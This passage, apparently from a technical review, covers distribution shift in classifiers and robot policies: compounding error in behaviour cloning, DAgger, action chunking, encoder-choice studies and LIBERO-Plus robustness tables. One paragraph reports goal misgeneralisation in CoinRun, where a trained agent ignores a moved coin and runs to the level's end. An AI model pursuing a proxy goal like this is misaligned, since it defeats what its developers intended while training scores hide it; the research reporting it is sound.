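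1 − exp(−m(τa − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)).

For example, if every nuisance weight has magnitude 0.1, with a = 0.3, σ = 1 and C = 1.5, the shift flips at least 68% of positive answers with 100 nuisance features and at least 99% with 200. The share rises because the total push grows in proportion to m, while its random part grows only with the square root of m. This push harms only the positive class, because it moves negative answers further from the boundary. Sanyal and colleagues therefore extend the result to mixtures of shifts, which can harm both classes.

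More data can make the problem worse when some labels are wrong. In their simulations with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, enlarging such a training set raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because there were more wrong labels to memorise. When all the labels were right, more data raised both accuracies.

They found the same reversal in real networks, using satellite images in which the region was a spurious clue to the label. They trained more than 400 networks, some on clean labels and some with label noise at a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, ID and OOD accuracy were inversely correlated. The correlation was positive among networks trained on clean labels, and positive but weaker among those that didn't fit all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early. So much noise would be unusual in a curated dataset, and the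 experiment shows that the reversal is possible, not that it is common. Early stopping is still an easy precaution.

A classifier can learn a shortcut even when every label is correct. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks in which the true feature predicts the label perfectly, as an animal's shape distinguishes a cow from a camel. Gradient descent still gave some weight to the background, for two reasons. First, separating a large, varied group of examples takes larger weights than separating a small one, so a bias towards small weights leads the classifier to use the background to help classify the many cows on grass. Second, gradient descent fits the common combinations of animal and background first, and then takes a very long time to remove the weight it has given to the background.

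### A policy's errors change its inputs

In these models of classification, the classifier's answers don't affect the shift, but a policy's actions partly create the shift it faces. If a driving policy steers slightly too far to the left, the next image shows the road from an angle that may be missing from the demonstrations, which makes another error more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total loss from errors in behaviour cloning can therefore grow with the square of the horizon (the number of steps in the task).

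Let T be the horizon, and let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the policy's average chance of choosing a different action from the expert, over the situations the expert visits.

1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it sees the situations on which ε was measured.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the error rate at that step. These rates add up to Tε.
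3. After the first mistake the policy may be in unfamiliar situations. In the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most T in total.

Multiplying the two gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) the expert's.

A classifier with an error rate of 0.1% makes an average of 0.1 errors on 100 separate images. If a policy has the same error rate per step, but every step after its first mistake is also wrong, it averages 4.9 wrong steps out of 100. With 200 images or steps, the classifier's errors double to 0.2, while the policy's almost quadruple to 18.8. Some tasks do make every step after a mistake wrong, so no general argument can guarantee slower than quadratic growth without further assumptions.

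### Expert labels for the states a policy visits

The obvious remedy is to show the policy how to act after a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) for this:

1. Train a policy on expert demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
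3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

The method returns whichever of the resulting policies does best in validation. Its guarantee has the form

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant,

where ε is now the lowest error rate that any single policy could reach on all the situations collected. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof replaces the policy with the expert one step at a time, and each replacement changes the cost by at most u times the chance that the two disagree.

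Growth is therefore linear only if mistakes are recoverable. If an expert could get a car back into its lane within a few steps, u is a small constant, but if the car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. With behaviour cloning, adding more laps by the human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and contained few examples of recovery. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart never fell off. This differs from the image experiments, where adding training images from the same source raised accuracy both in and out of distribution. A policy can have plenty of ID data and still lack examples of the situations its own errors lead to.

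DAgger is harder to use on a real machine than in a game. A partly trained policy has to control the machine, and a person has to label the correct action at each moment, which is awkward for someone who isn't holding the controls.

### Longer horizons and continuous actions

The quadratic bound assumes a fixed ε, but a longer demonstration also contains more labelled steps. Suppose n demonstrations of T steps reduce the error rate ε to c/(nT) for some constant c. The chance of any mistake during an attempt is then at most Tε = c/n, regardless of the horizon. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, cite a similar 2024 result by Foster and others, which shows that a long horizon may not harm behaviour cloning at all when it uses the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models.

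That result suits discrete choices, such as words or chess moves, where a policy can match the expert exactly. A robot's actions are usually continuous. No learned policy outputs exactly the expert's steering angle, so if any difference counts as a mistake, ε is 1 and the bounds are uninformative. Performance then depends on whether small differences shrink or grow over time. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by r and adds a new error e. With r = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 10e. With r = 1.1, it is about 138,000e after 100 steps.

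Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this kind of growth can happen even when disturbances die out exponentially fast, both without control and under the expert's control. On some such tasks, every smooth, deterministic policy learned from the expert's data has an execution error that exceeds its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that a learner can't tell apart using the demonstrations. Copying either expert well on the demonstrated states destabilises the other system. In a simulation of such a task, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

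This is a worst case that arises only in a carefully constructed task, and the proof does not cover every kind of policy. Action chunking is a widely used technique in which a policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before taking a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback. Many robot arms come close to meeting this condition because the policy only sends target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them.

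For systems that aren't stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, so that the data include the expert's corrections of small disturbances. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't require querying the expert repeatedly, but the expert must be able to recover from the noise, and a few disturbed demonstrations must do no damage.

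The theory may explain only part of why chunking works. A common explanation is that chunking shortens the horizon, since a policy that acts in chunks of ten makes a tenth as many decisions. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunking with a delayed policy, which decides at every step but from an observation several steps old. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, delayed policies did as well as chunking or better, so making fewer decisions can't be the main benefit. They still find that chunking reduces compounding error, because it relies on older observations. Older observations also suit data from human demonstrators, who react with a delay and whose actions were easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier. In addition, a chunking policy learns to predict actions at many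 different delays, which makes it behave like a group of policies whose errors partly cancel. Experiments on physical robots led to the same conclusions.

### One hundred steps

A simple example shows how much small changes in the error rate can matter. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step has the same independent chance p of an unrecoverable error, and the policy succeeds only if it makes none. Its success rate is then

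(1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

The policy succeeds in 90% of attempts when p = 0.1% and in 74% when p = 0.3%. A shift that lowers per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.7% thus reduces the success rate by 16 percentage points. On a test set of 1,000 separate frames, the same shift would add about two errors, too few to distinguish from chance.

A larger shift would reduce the success rate much more. Suppose step accuracy followed the Gaussian line with a ratio of 0.7, the same ratio that takes a classifier from 90% to 81.5%. Step accuracy would then fall from 99.9% to 98.5%, and the success rate would fall from 90% to 21%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the line extends to such rare errors.

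Compounding errors alone wouldn't eliminate the relationship between ID and OOD scores. If a shift triples every policy's per-step chance of error, a success rate of S becomes approximately S³. A policy at 90% falls to about 73% and one at 74% falls to about 41%, so the policies keep their order and lie on a smooth curve. The relationship would break down if some policies recovered from errors much better than others.

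### Recovery and persistent errors

Policies can recover from most errors in real tasks. A gripper that misses a cup, for example, can usually try again. If a policy makes an error in 0.3% of steps and recovers from two thirds of those errors, only 0.1% of steps lead to failure. Over 100 steps, recovery raises the success rate from 74% to 90%.

A shift can change how often a policy recovers from errors as well as how often it makes them. Suppose a shift triples the error rate to 0.9% of steps. If the policy still recovers from two thirds of its errors, success falls to 74%. If it recovers from only one third, success falls to 55%. Tests on separate images can't detect this difference because they don't measure recovery.

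Independence between steps is just as doubtful. Consecutive frames look alike, so a policy that misjudges the position of a cup because of a reflection will probably misjudge it in the next frame too. The effect of this persistence depends on the task:

- If one error is enough to cause failure, persistence helps at a given average error rate, because it concentrates the errors in fewer attempts. In the extreme case, a policy that is wrong at every step in 0.3% of attempts and never wrong in the others succeeds 99.7% of the time.
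- If the task tolerates brief errors, persistence does harm. Suppose a robot fails only after five wrong steps in a row, and 1% of steps are wrong. If the wrong steps are scattered at random, it almost never fails within 100 steps. If they come in runs of five, it fails in about 18% of attempts.

Feedback can make an error persist indefinitely. Ross and colleagues also trained policies to play Super Mario Bros. by copying an expert program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations didn't cover being pressed against one. The behaviour-cloning policy often ended up in that position and stayed there, because its view hardly changed and so its actions hardly changed either.

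Persistence also affects how to read a success rate. A robot that succeeds in 74% of attempts across many kitchens might fail about one time in four in each kitchen, or it might always succeed in 74% of the kitchens and always fail in the rest. Repeated trials in a single kitchen can't show which is true.

### Premises for reasoning from a classifier to a policy

The theory suggests that a developer choosing an image encoder for a robot can use accuracy on a shifted test set to predict which policy will succeed more often under shift, if four premises hold.

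- The shift in use must affect the candidate encoders in much the same way as the shift in the test. If the noise has a different shape, or one encoder's training data contained information about only one of the two shifts, the ranking can change.
- The test must count errors that matter for the action. Confusing two breeds of dog makes no difference to a robot that has to avoid both, while an error of two centimetres in a cup's position can ruin a grasp and never appear in a category score.
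- The test images must cover the situations that the policy will reach, including those that follow its own mistakes. Images recorded while an expert was in control leave most of these out.
- The policies built on the encoders must recover about equally well, and their errors must last about equally long.

Developers can partly check the first two premises with images alone, by testing on several shifts and by measuring position as well as category. The third and fourth depend on how the policy behaves after it makes an error, so checking them requires running the policy.

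## Do image-recognition measures predict which robot policies hold up?

Researchers can test whether image-recognition scores help a developer choose an encoder for a robot by pairing several encoders with the same policy. They train each pair on the same demonstrations and compare how often the robot succeeds. Most of these studies freeze the encoder, so only the layers above it learn the task. Differences in success then come from the encoder or from how the policy uses its output.

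### Encoders under changes of light, texture and clutter

*What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) compared 15 encoders on ten simulated tasks. Five were kitchen tasks, such as opening a microwave, and five were tabletop tasks, such as hammering in a nail. Four of the encoders (R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP) were developed for robot control and trained largely on videos of people handling objects. The other 11 were trained on ImageNet or other general image collections.

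For each task, Burns and colleagues trained a small network on top of the frozen encoder to copy ten demonstrations, using three random seeds and two camera positions. This gave 60 policies per encoder. They then ran each policy in the training conditions and under ten synthetic shifts that were absent from training. The shifts changed the lighting or textures, or added one, three or nine stray objects.

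R3M and VIP comfortably beat standard ImageNet encoders in the training conditions, but not after the shifts. The best of the four manipulation encoders then ranked seventh of the 15, and a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet with the image-only method DINO did better than R3M, VIP and MVP. The average success rate of the smaller version of MVP fell from 39.86% to 6.63%. When the team fine-tuned encoders on the kitchen tasks, with 25 demonstrations instead of ten, those from outside robotics still did better.

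Training on images that resemble the robot's own view was therefore not enough to make a policy robust. Burns and colleagues suspect that data augmentation mattered more than whether an encoder learned from labels. DINO and similar methods alter colours and blur images during training, much as a change of lighting does, while the four manipulation encoders used random crops or no augmentation. This fits the ImageNet evidence that robustness to a shift comes mostly from training data that covers it. But the encoders also differ in architecture, size and training objective, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

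### What predicted success after the shift

Burns and colleagues then looked for an easily computed score that would have predicted these results. They tried ImageNet accuracy under linear probing, and shape bias. To measure shape bias, researchers show a classifier images that combine one category's shape with another's texture, such as a teapot covered in fur. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. Earlier work had linked higher shape bias to greater robustness in ImageNet classifiers.

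They also tried a segmentation score that applies only to vision transformers. These networks divide an image into patches, and their attention heads give each patch a weight. Burns and colleagues averaged the weights over the heads in the last layer and compared the resulting region A with the true outline B of an object in labelled photographs:

Jaccard index = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The index is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Most of these encoders weren't trained to outline objects, so a high score is a by-product of their training.

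Among vision transformers, the segmentation score predicted success after the shift well, but ImageNet accuracy and shape bias did not. The transformers with the highest segmentation scores also kept the highest success rates as the number of stray objects grew. Success after the shift tended to rise with success in the training conditions, a loose version of accuracy on the line, but some encoders, including the smaller MVP, were far off the trend.

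The contrast between the predictors is less certain than it looks, because the scores cover different encoders. Burns and colleagues left five encoders, including all four manipulation encoders, out of the ImageNet and shape-bias comparisons because they had no ready-made ImageNet classifier. As a result, the comparison for ImageNet accuracy includes seven vision transformers, while the one for segmentation includes ten. The encoder that fell to 6.63% is only in the segmentation comparison. Shape bias looked promising for ResNets, but only three ResNets had a shape-bias score.

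A small physical test agreed with the segmentation result. After 50 demonstrations, a two-armed robot had to pick up a screwdriver placed in new positions and lit from another direction. The policy that started from MoCo-v3, an ImageNet encoder with a high segmentation score, succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, and the one that started from MVP succeeded in none. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time (two-sided Fisher test). The comparison also covers only two encoders and lacks success rates for the original conditions, so the MoCo-v3 policy may have been better overall rather than more robust.

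### Dividing the scene into objects

If separating objects from their background makes a policy robust, building that separation into the encoder should help. Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) tested such an encoder in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*. It groups the patch features of DINOv2, a general encoder from Meta, into ten vectors called slots, which compete for patches so that each tends to cover one object. The researchers compared it with standard encoders, using the same policy with each, while changing the lighting and textures and adding distracting objects.

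On four tasks with a physical robot arm, the policy with slots had an overall success rate of 48%, clearly better than the policy with ordinary DINOv2 features. A version whose encoder had also trained on robot videos reached 56%. Chapin and colleagues were surprised that a plain ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels did about as well as the version trained on robot videos.

Outlining objects wasn't enough. Another encoder in the study used a separate segmentation model to cut out each object and passed on its appearance without its position. Its policies failed to learn the tasks. The researchers attribute this to the missing positions, which they had left out deliberately, and to masks that changed from frame to frame. The slots also had problems in very cluttered scenes, where one slot could merge several objects.

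### Predictors that change with the environment

A robot needs to know where things are, so an encoder's usefulness may depend on how much of the physical scene a simple model can recover from its output. In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with nine encoders. They trained linear layers to predict the exact state of a simulated scene from each encoder's features. That state included each object's position, orientation, size and material, the lighting, and the robot's pose. For each quantity, they rescaled the scores so that the worst encoder got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged each encoder's scores across the quantities.

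They also trained a policy on each frozen encoder, using 50 demonstrations per task. The table gives the correlation between several scores and policy success across the encoders. SimplerEnv imitates real laboratory setups with two robots.

| Score | MetaWorld | RoboCasa | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.59 | 0.24 | −0.66 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
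| Shape bias | −0.91 | −0.29 | 0.63 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Segmentation | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.48 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Success after five demonstrations per task | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.62 | −0.13 | 0.35 |
| State decoding | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The averages near zero hide large differences between environments. ImageNet accuracy was a fair guide to robustness in MetaWorld, whose images look like cartoons, but correlated negatively with it for the Google robot. Shape bias showed the opposite pattern. With nine encoders, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. State decoding passes that threshold in all four environments, though barely in two. The only other significant correlation in the table is the negative one for shape bias in MetaWorld.

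Dong and colleagues also measured how large the ranking errors were. For each encoder, they found the largest difference in success rate between it and any encoder that the score ranked in the wrong order relative to it. These differences averaged 14 percentage points when the score was ImageNet accuracy and 3.5 when it was state decoding.

The two studies measure different things, so the segmentation result does not necessarily contradict Burns and colleagues. Dong and colleagues mostly measured success in conditions like those of training. Only RoboCasa has a substantial shift between training and test scenes. Segmentation had its best correlation there, 0.53, but that is still too low to rule out chance. The two studies probably also computed their segmentation scores differently, since at least two of the nine encoders are ResNets, which have no attention heads.

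Some evidence suggests that state decoding contributes to policy success rather than only correlating with it. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders in MetaWorld and trained them to predict the state at the same time, success rose by 3 to 7 points. In a test with five encoders and two tasks, state decoding in simulation also tracked success on a real arm. Neither experiment deliberately changed the conditions after training, so they are better evidence that state decoding predicts good policies than that it predicts robust ones.

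### Twenty encoders on two-armed robots

*HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026), a larger study, found weaker predictors. It paired 20 encoders with one policy in two simulated suites of 12 tasks each, with humanoid robots in RoboCasa kitchens and two-armed robots in RoboTwin. For the nine encoders with comparable ImageNet accuracies, the rank correlation between accuracy and success was 0.07 in RoboCasa and 0.38 in RoboTwin, and neither differs reliably from zero. Published scores for segmentation, depth and matching points between images predicted success no better.

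The best of their own measures tested whether a small network could work out the commanded motion from two camera frames. Across the vision encoders, the network's error had a correlation of −0.75 with success in RoboTwin but only −0.47 in RoboCasa, so encoders with lower errors tended to succeed more. For decoding the robot's own configuration, the correlations were −0.62 and −0.39. Decoding the robot's configuration is a narrower test than Dong and colleagues' decoding of the whole scene, so these weaker correlations don't refute their result.

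These correlations were of limited use for choosing an encoder. Among the five encoders with the lowest motion error, the best reached 53.2% in RoboTwin, close to the overall best of 53.7%. But in RoboCasa, with a separate policy for each task, the best of the five reached only 32.6%. The best encoder overall reached 43.2%, and the best of five chosen at random would average 36.3%.

The way a policy uses an encoder's output can affect its success as much as the choice of encoder. When Liang and colleagues averaged all the patches of each camera view into one vector, success rates in RoboCasa fell from 32.3% to 9.9% with DINOv2 and from 31.2% to 6.4% with its successor, DINOv3. These drops are about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 20 encoders. Averaging can preserve information about what is in an image, but it discards much of the information about where to put a gripper.

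DINOv3 beat DINOv2 on all the shifted ImageNet sets, but under the same robot policy it did worse at each of three matched sizes, by 1 to 9 points in RoboCasa and 19 to 22 in RoboTwin. The comparison is indirect, because the image scores come from larger versions of the models than the robot results do. Fine-tuning also reduced DINOv2's lead at the middle size in RoboTwin from 19 points to 3, and in RoboCasa it put DINOv3 ahead.

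### Testing the predictor under the same shift

Most of the scores so far come from unshifted images. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) compares such scores with scores measured after a shift. The team trained 240 encoders on simulated images of a robot finger and a cube, then used reinforcement learning to train 11,520 policies on top of them to touch the cube or push it to a target.

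The encoders were trained on cubes in eight colours, but the policies were trained on only four of those. This separates two kinds of shift, because the other four colours are new only to the policy, while colours outside the eight are new to both the policy and the encoder.

A policy's reward in training conditions predicted its reward under the first kind of shift but not under the second. State decoding on ordinary images followed much the same pattern. Decoding on images with the new colours predicted which policies would cope with new colours, mainly through how accurately the cube's position and rotation were decoded. This is probably because the encoder's errors on unfamiliar images change what reaches the policy, and tests on familiar images don't measure those errors.

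This method is practical for developers because measuring the score takes a few labelled images from the new conditions, and training the decoder took about a thousandth of the computation needed to learn to touch the cube. Träuble and colleagues also ran 960 of the simulation-trained policies on the real robot without retraining, and the best-performing ones tended to have encoders that decoded real images well. They then chose 50 policies by this score and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% of these policies brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube.

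The encoders were small, though, compressing each image to ten numbers, and were trained on pictures of this one robot, so the study doesn't show that the same score would rank large general encoders in a kitchen. The score also requires images of the new conditions, so it can't be used for conditions for which no images exist.

### From simulation to hardware

For most robots, simulation is the cheapest way to test an encoder. In *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) checked whether results in simulation predict results on real robots, using five encoders, three robots and five tasks. On four of the tasks, they trained one set of policies on simulated demonstrations and another on real ones, then tested the first set in simulation and the second on real robots. Across the 20 encoder-task pairs, simulated and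 real success had a correlation of 0.895 (the paper's introduction gives 0.929).

Part of this agreement comes from the tasks, because reaching a position was easy in both settings and pushing a cube was hard in both. Within single tasks, the correlations calculated from the published success rates are between 0.66 and 0.79, each from only five encoders. This agreement is still useful, since an existing simulated benchmark that matched the physical setups less closely had a correlation of −0.475 with real success.

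Policies trained in simulation mostly failed on real robots. With every encoder, the success rate fell from at least 80% to 0% for reaching a position and from at least 70% to 0% for picking up a bottle. A policy whose encoder had no pre-training opened a drawer in 30% of real attempts, more than any policy with a pre-trained encoder. The exception was navigation to a place shown in a photograph, which the policy with the best encoder completed in 9 of 10 real attempts. The navigation policies had trained by reinforcement learning in 800 indoor scenes, while the others had copied at most 150 demonstrations of one task. Silwal and colleagues didn't test the effects of these differences separately, but their results show that pre-training on real images isn't enough to protect a policy from the shift from simulation to hardware.

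### When fine-tuning is what varies

One study did find that ImageNet accuracy predicts robustness. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) used model-based reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns to predict the results of its actions and practises on those predictions. The study compared two pre-trained encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, each frozen, partly fine-tuned or fully fine-tuned, with a network trained from scratch. The tasks were picking up objects from a table and driving on a simulated motorway.

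In the tabletop task, the network trained from scratch did best in training conditions, but it did worse than a robot acting at random when the table had a new wood texture. Partly fine-tuned DINOv2 lost 28% of its score. On the motorway, when conditions changed from sunshine to foggy and rainy nights, the network trained from scratch lost 87% of its score and frozen DINOv2 lost 33%.

Under these hard shifts, ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with the policy's score (0.92 for driving and 0.86 for the table), as did the segmentation score (0.80 and 0.81). Performance in training conditions correlated negatively (−0.22 and −0.50). This result doesn't contradict Burns and colleagues, because the versions differ mainly in how much fine-tuning changed them. Full fine-tuning made the encoders rely on details such as the table's texture and erased much of their ability to classify ImageNet images,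 so ImageNet accuracy served as a measure of how much they had forgotten.

A developer could use ImageNet accuracy to check whether fine-tuning has damaged an encoder, but picking the version with the highest score would be a mistake. In Jones and colleagues' tests, that was always the frozen version, yet the partly fine-tuned version did better under the hardest shift in three of four cases.

### Natural-shift scores and policy robustness

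Nearly all the ImageNet scores in these correlations measure clean accuracy, not the effective robustness that Taori and colleagues defined. A weak link between clean accuracy and policy success therefore doesn't show whether effective robustness matters for robots.

*HIVE-Bench* does include one score from a natural shift, accuracy on ImageNetV2. Across four sizes of DINOv2, this score had a rank correlation with policy success of 0.40 in RoboCasa and 0.80 in RoboTwin. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy gave the same correlations, presumably because both tests rank the four sizes in the same order. With four points, even 0.80 is weak evidence (p = 0.33). The success rates also come from the suites' standard tests, so the correlations don't measure how much performance the policies lose under a shift.

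CLIP provides indirect evidence. It lies well above the trend line on natural ImageNet shifts, as Miller and colleagues also found, but it often performs poorly as a frozen encoder for manipulation. It ranked last of 20 in RoboCasa and 18th in RoboTwin, and had the lowest average success on Silwal and colleagues' physical robots. *X-IL* (2025) also reports that frozen CLIP encoders did badly on most RoboCasa tasks while fine-tuned ResNets did well, but that comparison doesn't separate the choice of encoder from the effect of fine-tuning.

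*Simple but Effective* (2021) found that robots navigating to a named kind of object succeeded more often with CLIP encoders than with ImageNet ones. Of the two ResNet-50 encoders, the one with higher ImageNet accuracy didn't lead to higher success. Finding an object depends heavily on recognising it, while grasping it also requires knowing its precise position, so the same encoder can work well for one task and fail at the other.

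These CLIP results show that high effective robustness on photographs doesn't guarantee a good policy. Most of them come from tests without a distribution shift, so they don't show whether that robustness helps a policy keep succeeding when conditions change.

A direct test would calculate ρ for each encoder on test sets such as ObjectNet and correlate it with an equivalent measure for each policy, which is its success after a shift minus the success predicted from its score in training conditions. An experiment like Burns and colleagues' already produces the data for the policy measure, since it runs every policy in both conditions. It would need more encoders, because with 15, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations above about 0.5.

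## Simulated robots and game agents under controlled changes

A simulator lets researchers move a camera or reword an instruction, keep everything else the same, and run a policy thousands of times. The encoder studies used such tests to compare a single component of the policy. Other researchers have tested complete policies this way, first video game agents and more recently most of the well-known VLAs.

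### Game agents and the moved coin

CoinRun, a platform game OpenAI released in 2018, generates its levels randomly, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new ones. Procgen, a later collection of 16 such games, gave similar results, and in some games agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so this was ordinary overfitting, not a distribution shift.

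In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was in its normal place at the far right and touching it earned the reward. They then shifted the setup by putting the coin somewhere else. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This failure, in which an agent keeps its skills after a shift but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, is usually called goal misgeneralisation. The agent's training score couldn't reveal the problem because running to the right and fetching the coin had always earned the same reward.

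### Ten policies and seven kinds of change

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Researchers usually fine-tune a VLA on demonstrations of 40 of these tasks and then test it on the same tasks, where many VLAs now succeed in more than 95% of attempts. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs after changing one of seven things:

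- **Camera:** the camera that films the whole scene moves up to twice as far away, circles the scene or turns by 2 to 10 degrees.
- **Start:** the arm begins with its joints at different angles.
- **Noise:** blur or fog degrades the images.
- **Layout:** extra objects appear, or the target object lies somewhere else.
- **Light:** the brightness, colour, direction or shadows change.
- **Words:** the instruction is longer or less direct.
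- **Surfaces:** the walls, table or floor have new textures.

The table gives success rates in percent. OpenVLA-OFT is a faster and more precise version of OpenVLA. OFT-w is the same policy without the wrist camera, and OFT-m learned all four LIBERO task groups together instead of one group at a time. The last row gives the rank correlation between each column and the normal scores, calculated from the table.

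| Policy | Normal | Camera | Start | Noise | Layout | Light | Words | Surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT-m | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 87.9 | 80.1 | 90.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OFT-w | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
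| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 17.6 | 63.9 | 31.0 | 67.0 | 50.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 67.7 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 12.2 | 39.4 | 29.4 | 44.2 | 14.5 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| Average | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 50.8 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 67.5 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

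Moving the camera cuts UniVLA's success rate from 95.2% to 4.3%. OpenVLA-OFT scores only two points higher than UniVLA under normal conditions, but it falls to 59.7% when the camera moves. π0-fast has the highest success rate with a moved camera, 66.4%, although seven of the ten policies score higher than its 85.5% under normal conditions.

With ten policies, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations for layout, light, words and surfaces pass that threshold, so policies with better LIBERO scores tend to do better under those changes. The correlation for the camera is 0.59, which falls short, but it rises to 0.90 without π0-fast. The normal scores would therefore have ranked the other nine policies quite well for a moved camera, but they would have placed π0-fast, the best policy under that change, eighth.

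Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT under two changes at once. The policy consistently kept a smaller share of its success rate than it would have if the two effects were independent. For example, if one change preserves 80% of the success rate and another preserves 70%, independent effects would together preserve 56%. A robot in a new room usually faces new light, new surfaces and a new viewpoint together, so tests of one change at a time probably overstate how well it will do.

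### Why ten policies don't give a baseline

Calculating each policy's effective robustness (ρ) would require a baseline, but a line fitted to the ten camera results on the logit scale explains only half of the variation. The fits for Taori and colleagues' 78 image classifiers were much closer.

Six of the ten policies score between 94% and 98% under normal conditions. A typical LIBERO test has 2,000 attempts, so chance alone makes a score of 97% uncertain by about three quarters of a point in either direction, which is too much to tell which of the top three policies is best. On the logit scale, the half-point gap between OpenVLA-OFT and OFT-m is as large as the gap between 76.5% and 79.8%. With a moved camera, the same six policies range from 4.3% to 59.7%, so most of the information about the line's slope comes from the four weaker policies.

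Five of the ten policies are OpenVLA or models derived from it, so their results aren't independent evidence of how an ordinary policy behaves.

Their training data also differ, whereas Taori and colleagues fitted their baseline to models trained only on ImageNet. OpenVLA was trained on more than 970,000 recordings of robots before it was fine-tuned on LIBERO. π0 and π0-fast were trained on a different, deliberately diverse mixture of data, and RIPT-VLA was also trained in the simulator with reinforcement learning. If π0-fast's earlier training included many camera positions, a moved camera was less out-of-distribution for it than for the others, just as drawings were less out-of-distribution for CLIP than for an ImageNet classifier.

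The same camera change can be a larger shift for some policies than for others. Moving the scene camera alters every image that a policy without a wrist camera receives, while a policy with a wrist camera still gets one familiar view. OFT-w, which has no wrist camera, scores only 1.8 points below OpenVLA-OFT under normal conditions but 43 points below it when the scene camera moves. All five policies without a wrist camera score below 17% under that change. Using a single baseline for both groups would credit the learned policy with robustness that comes from the extra camera.

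### Stable scores and ignored inputs

A policy can keep a high score after a change because it barely uses the input that changed. Fei and colleagues investigated this after finding that several policies lost only about ten points under new lighting. When they replaced every camera image with a black frame, success fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the scene camera and left the wrist camera on, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. Lighting changes mainly affect the scene camera's image, so the wrist camera probably explains much of the stability. This robustness is useful, but it depends on the wrist camera working.

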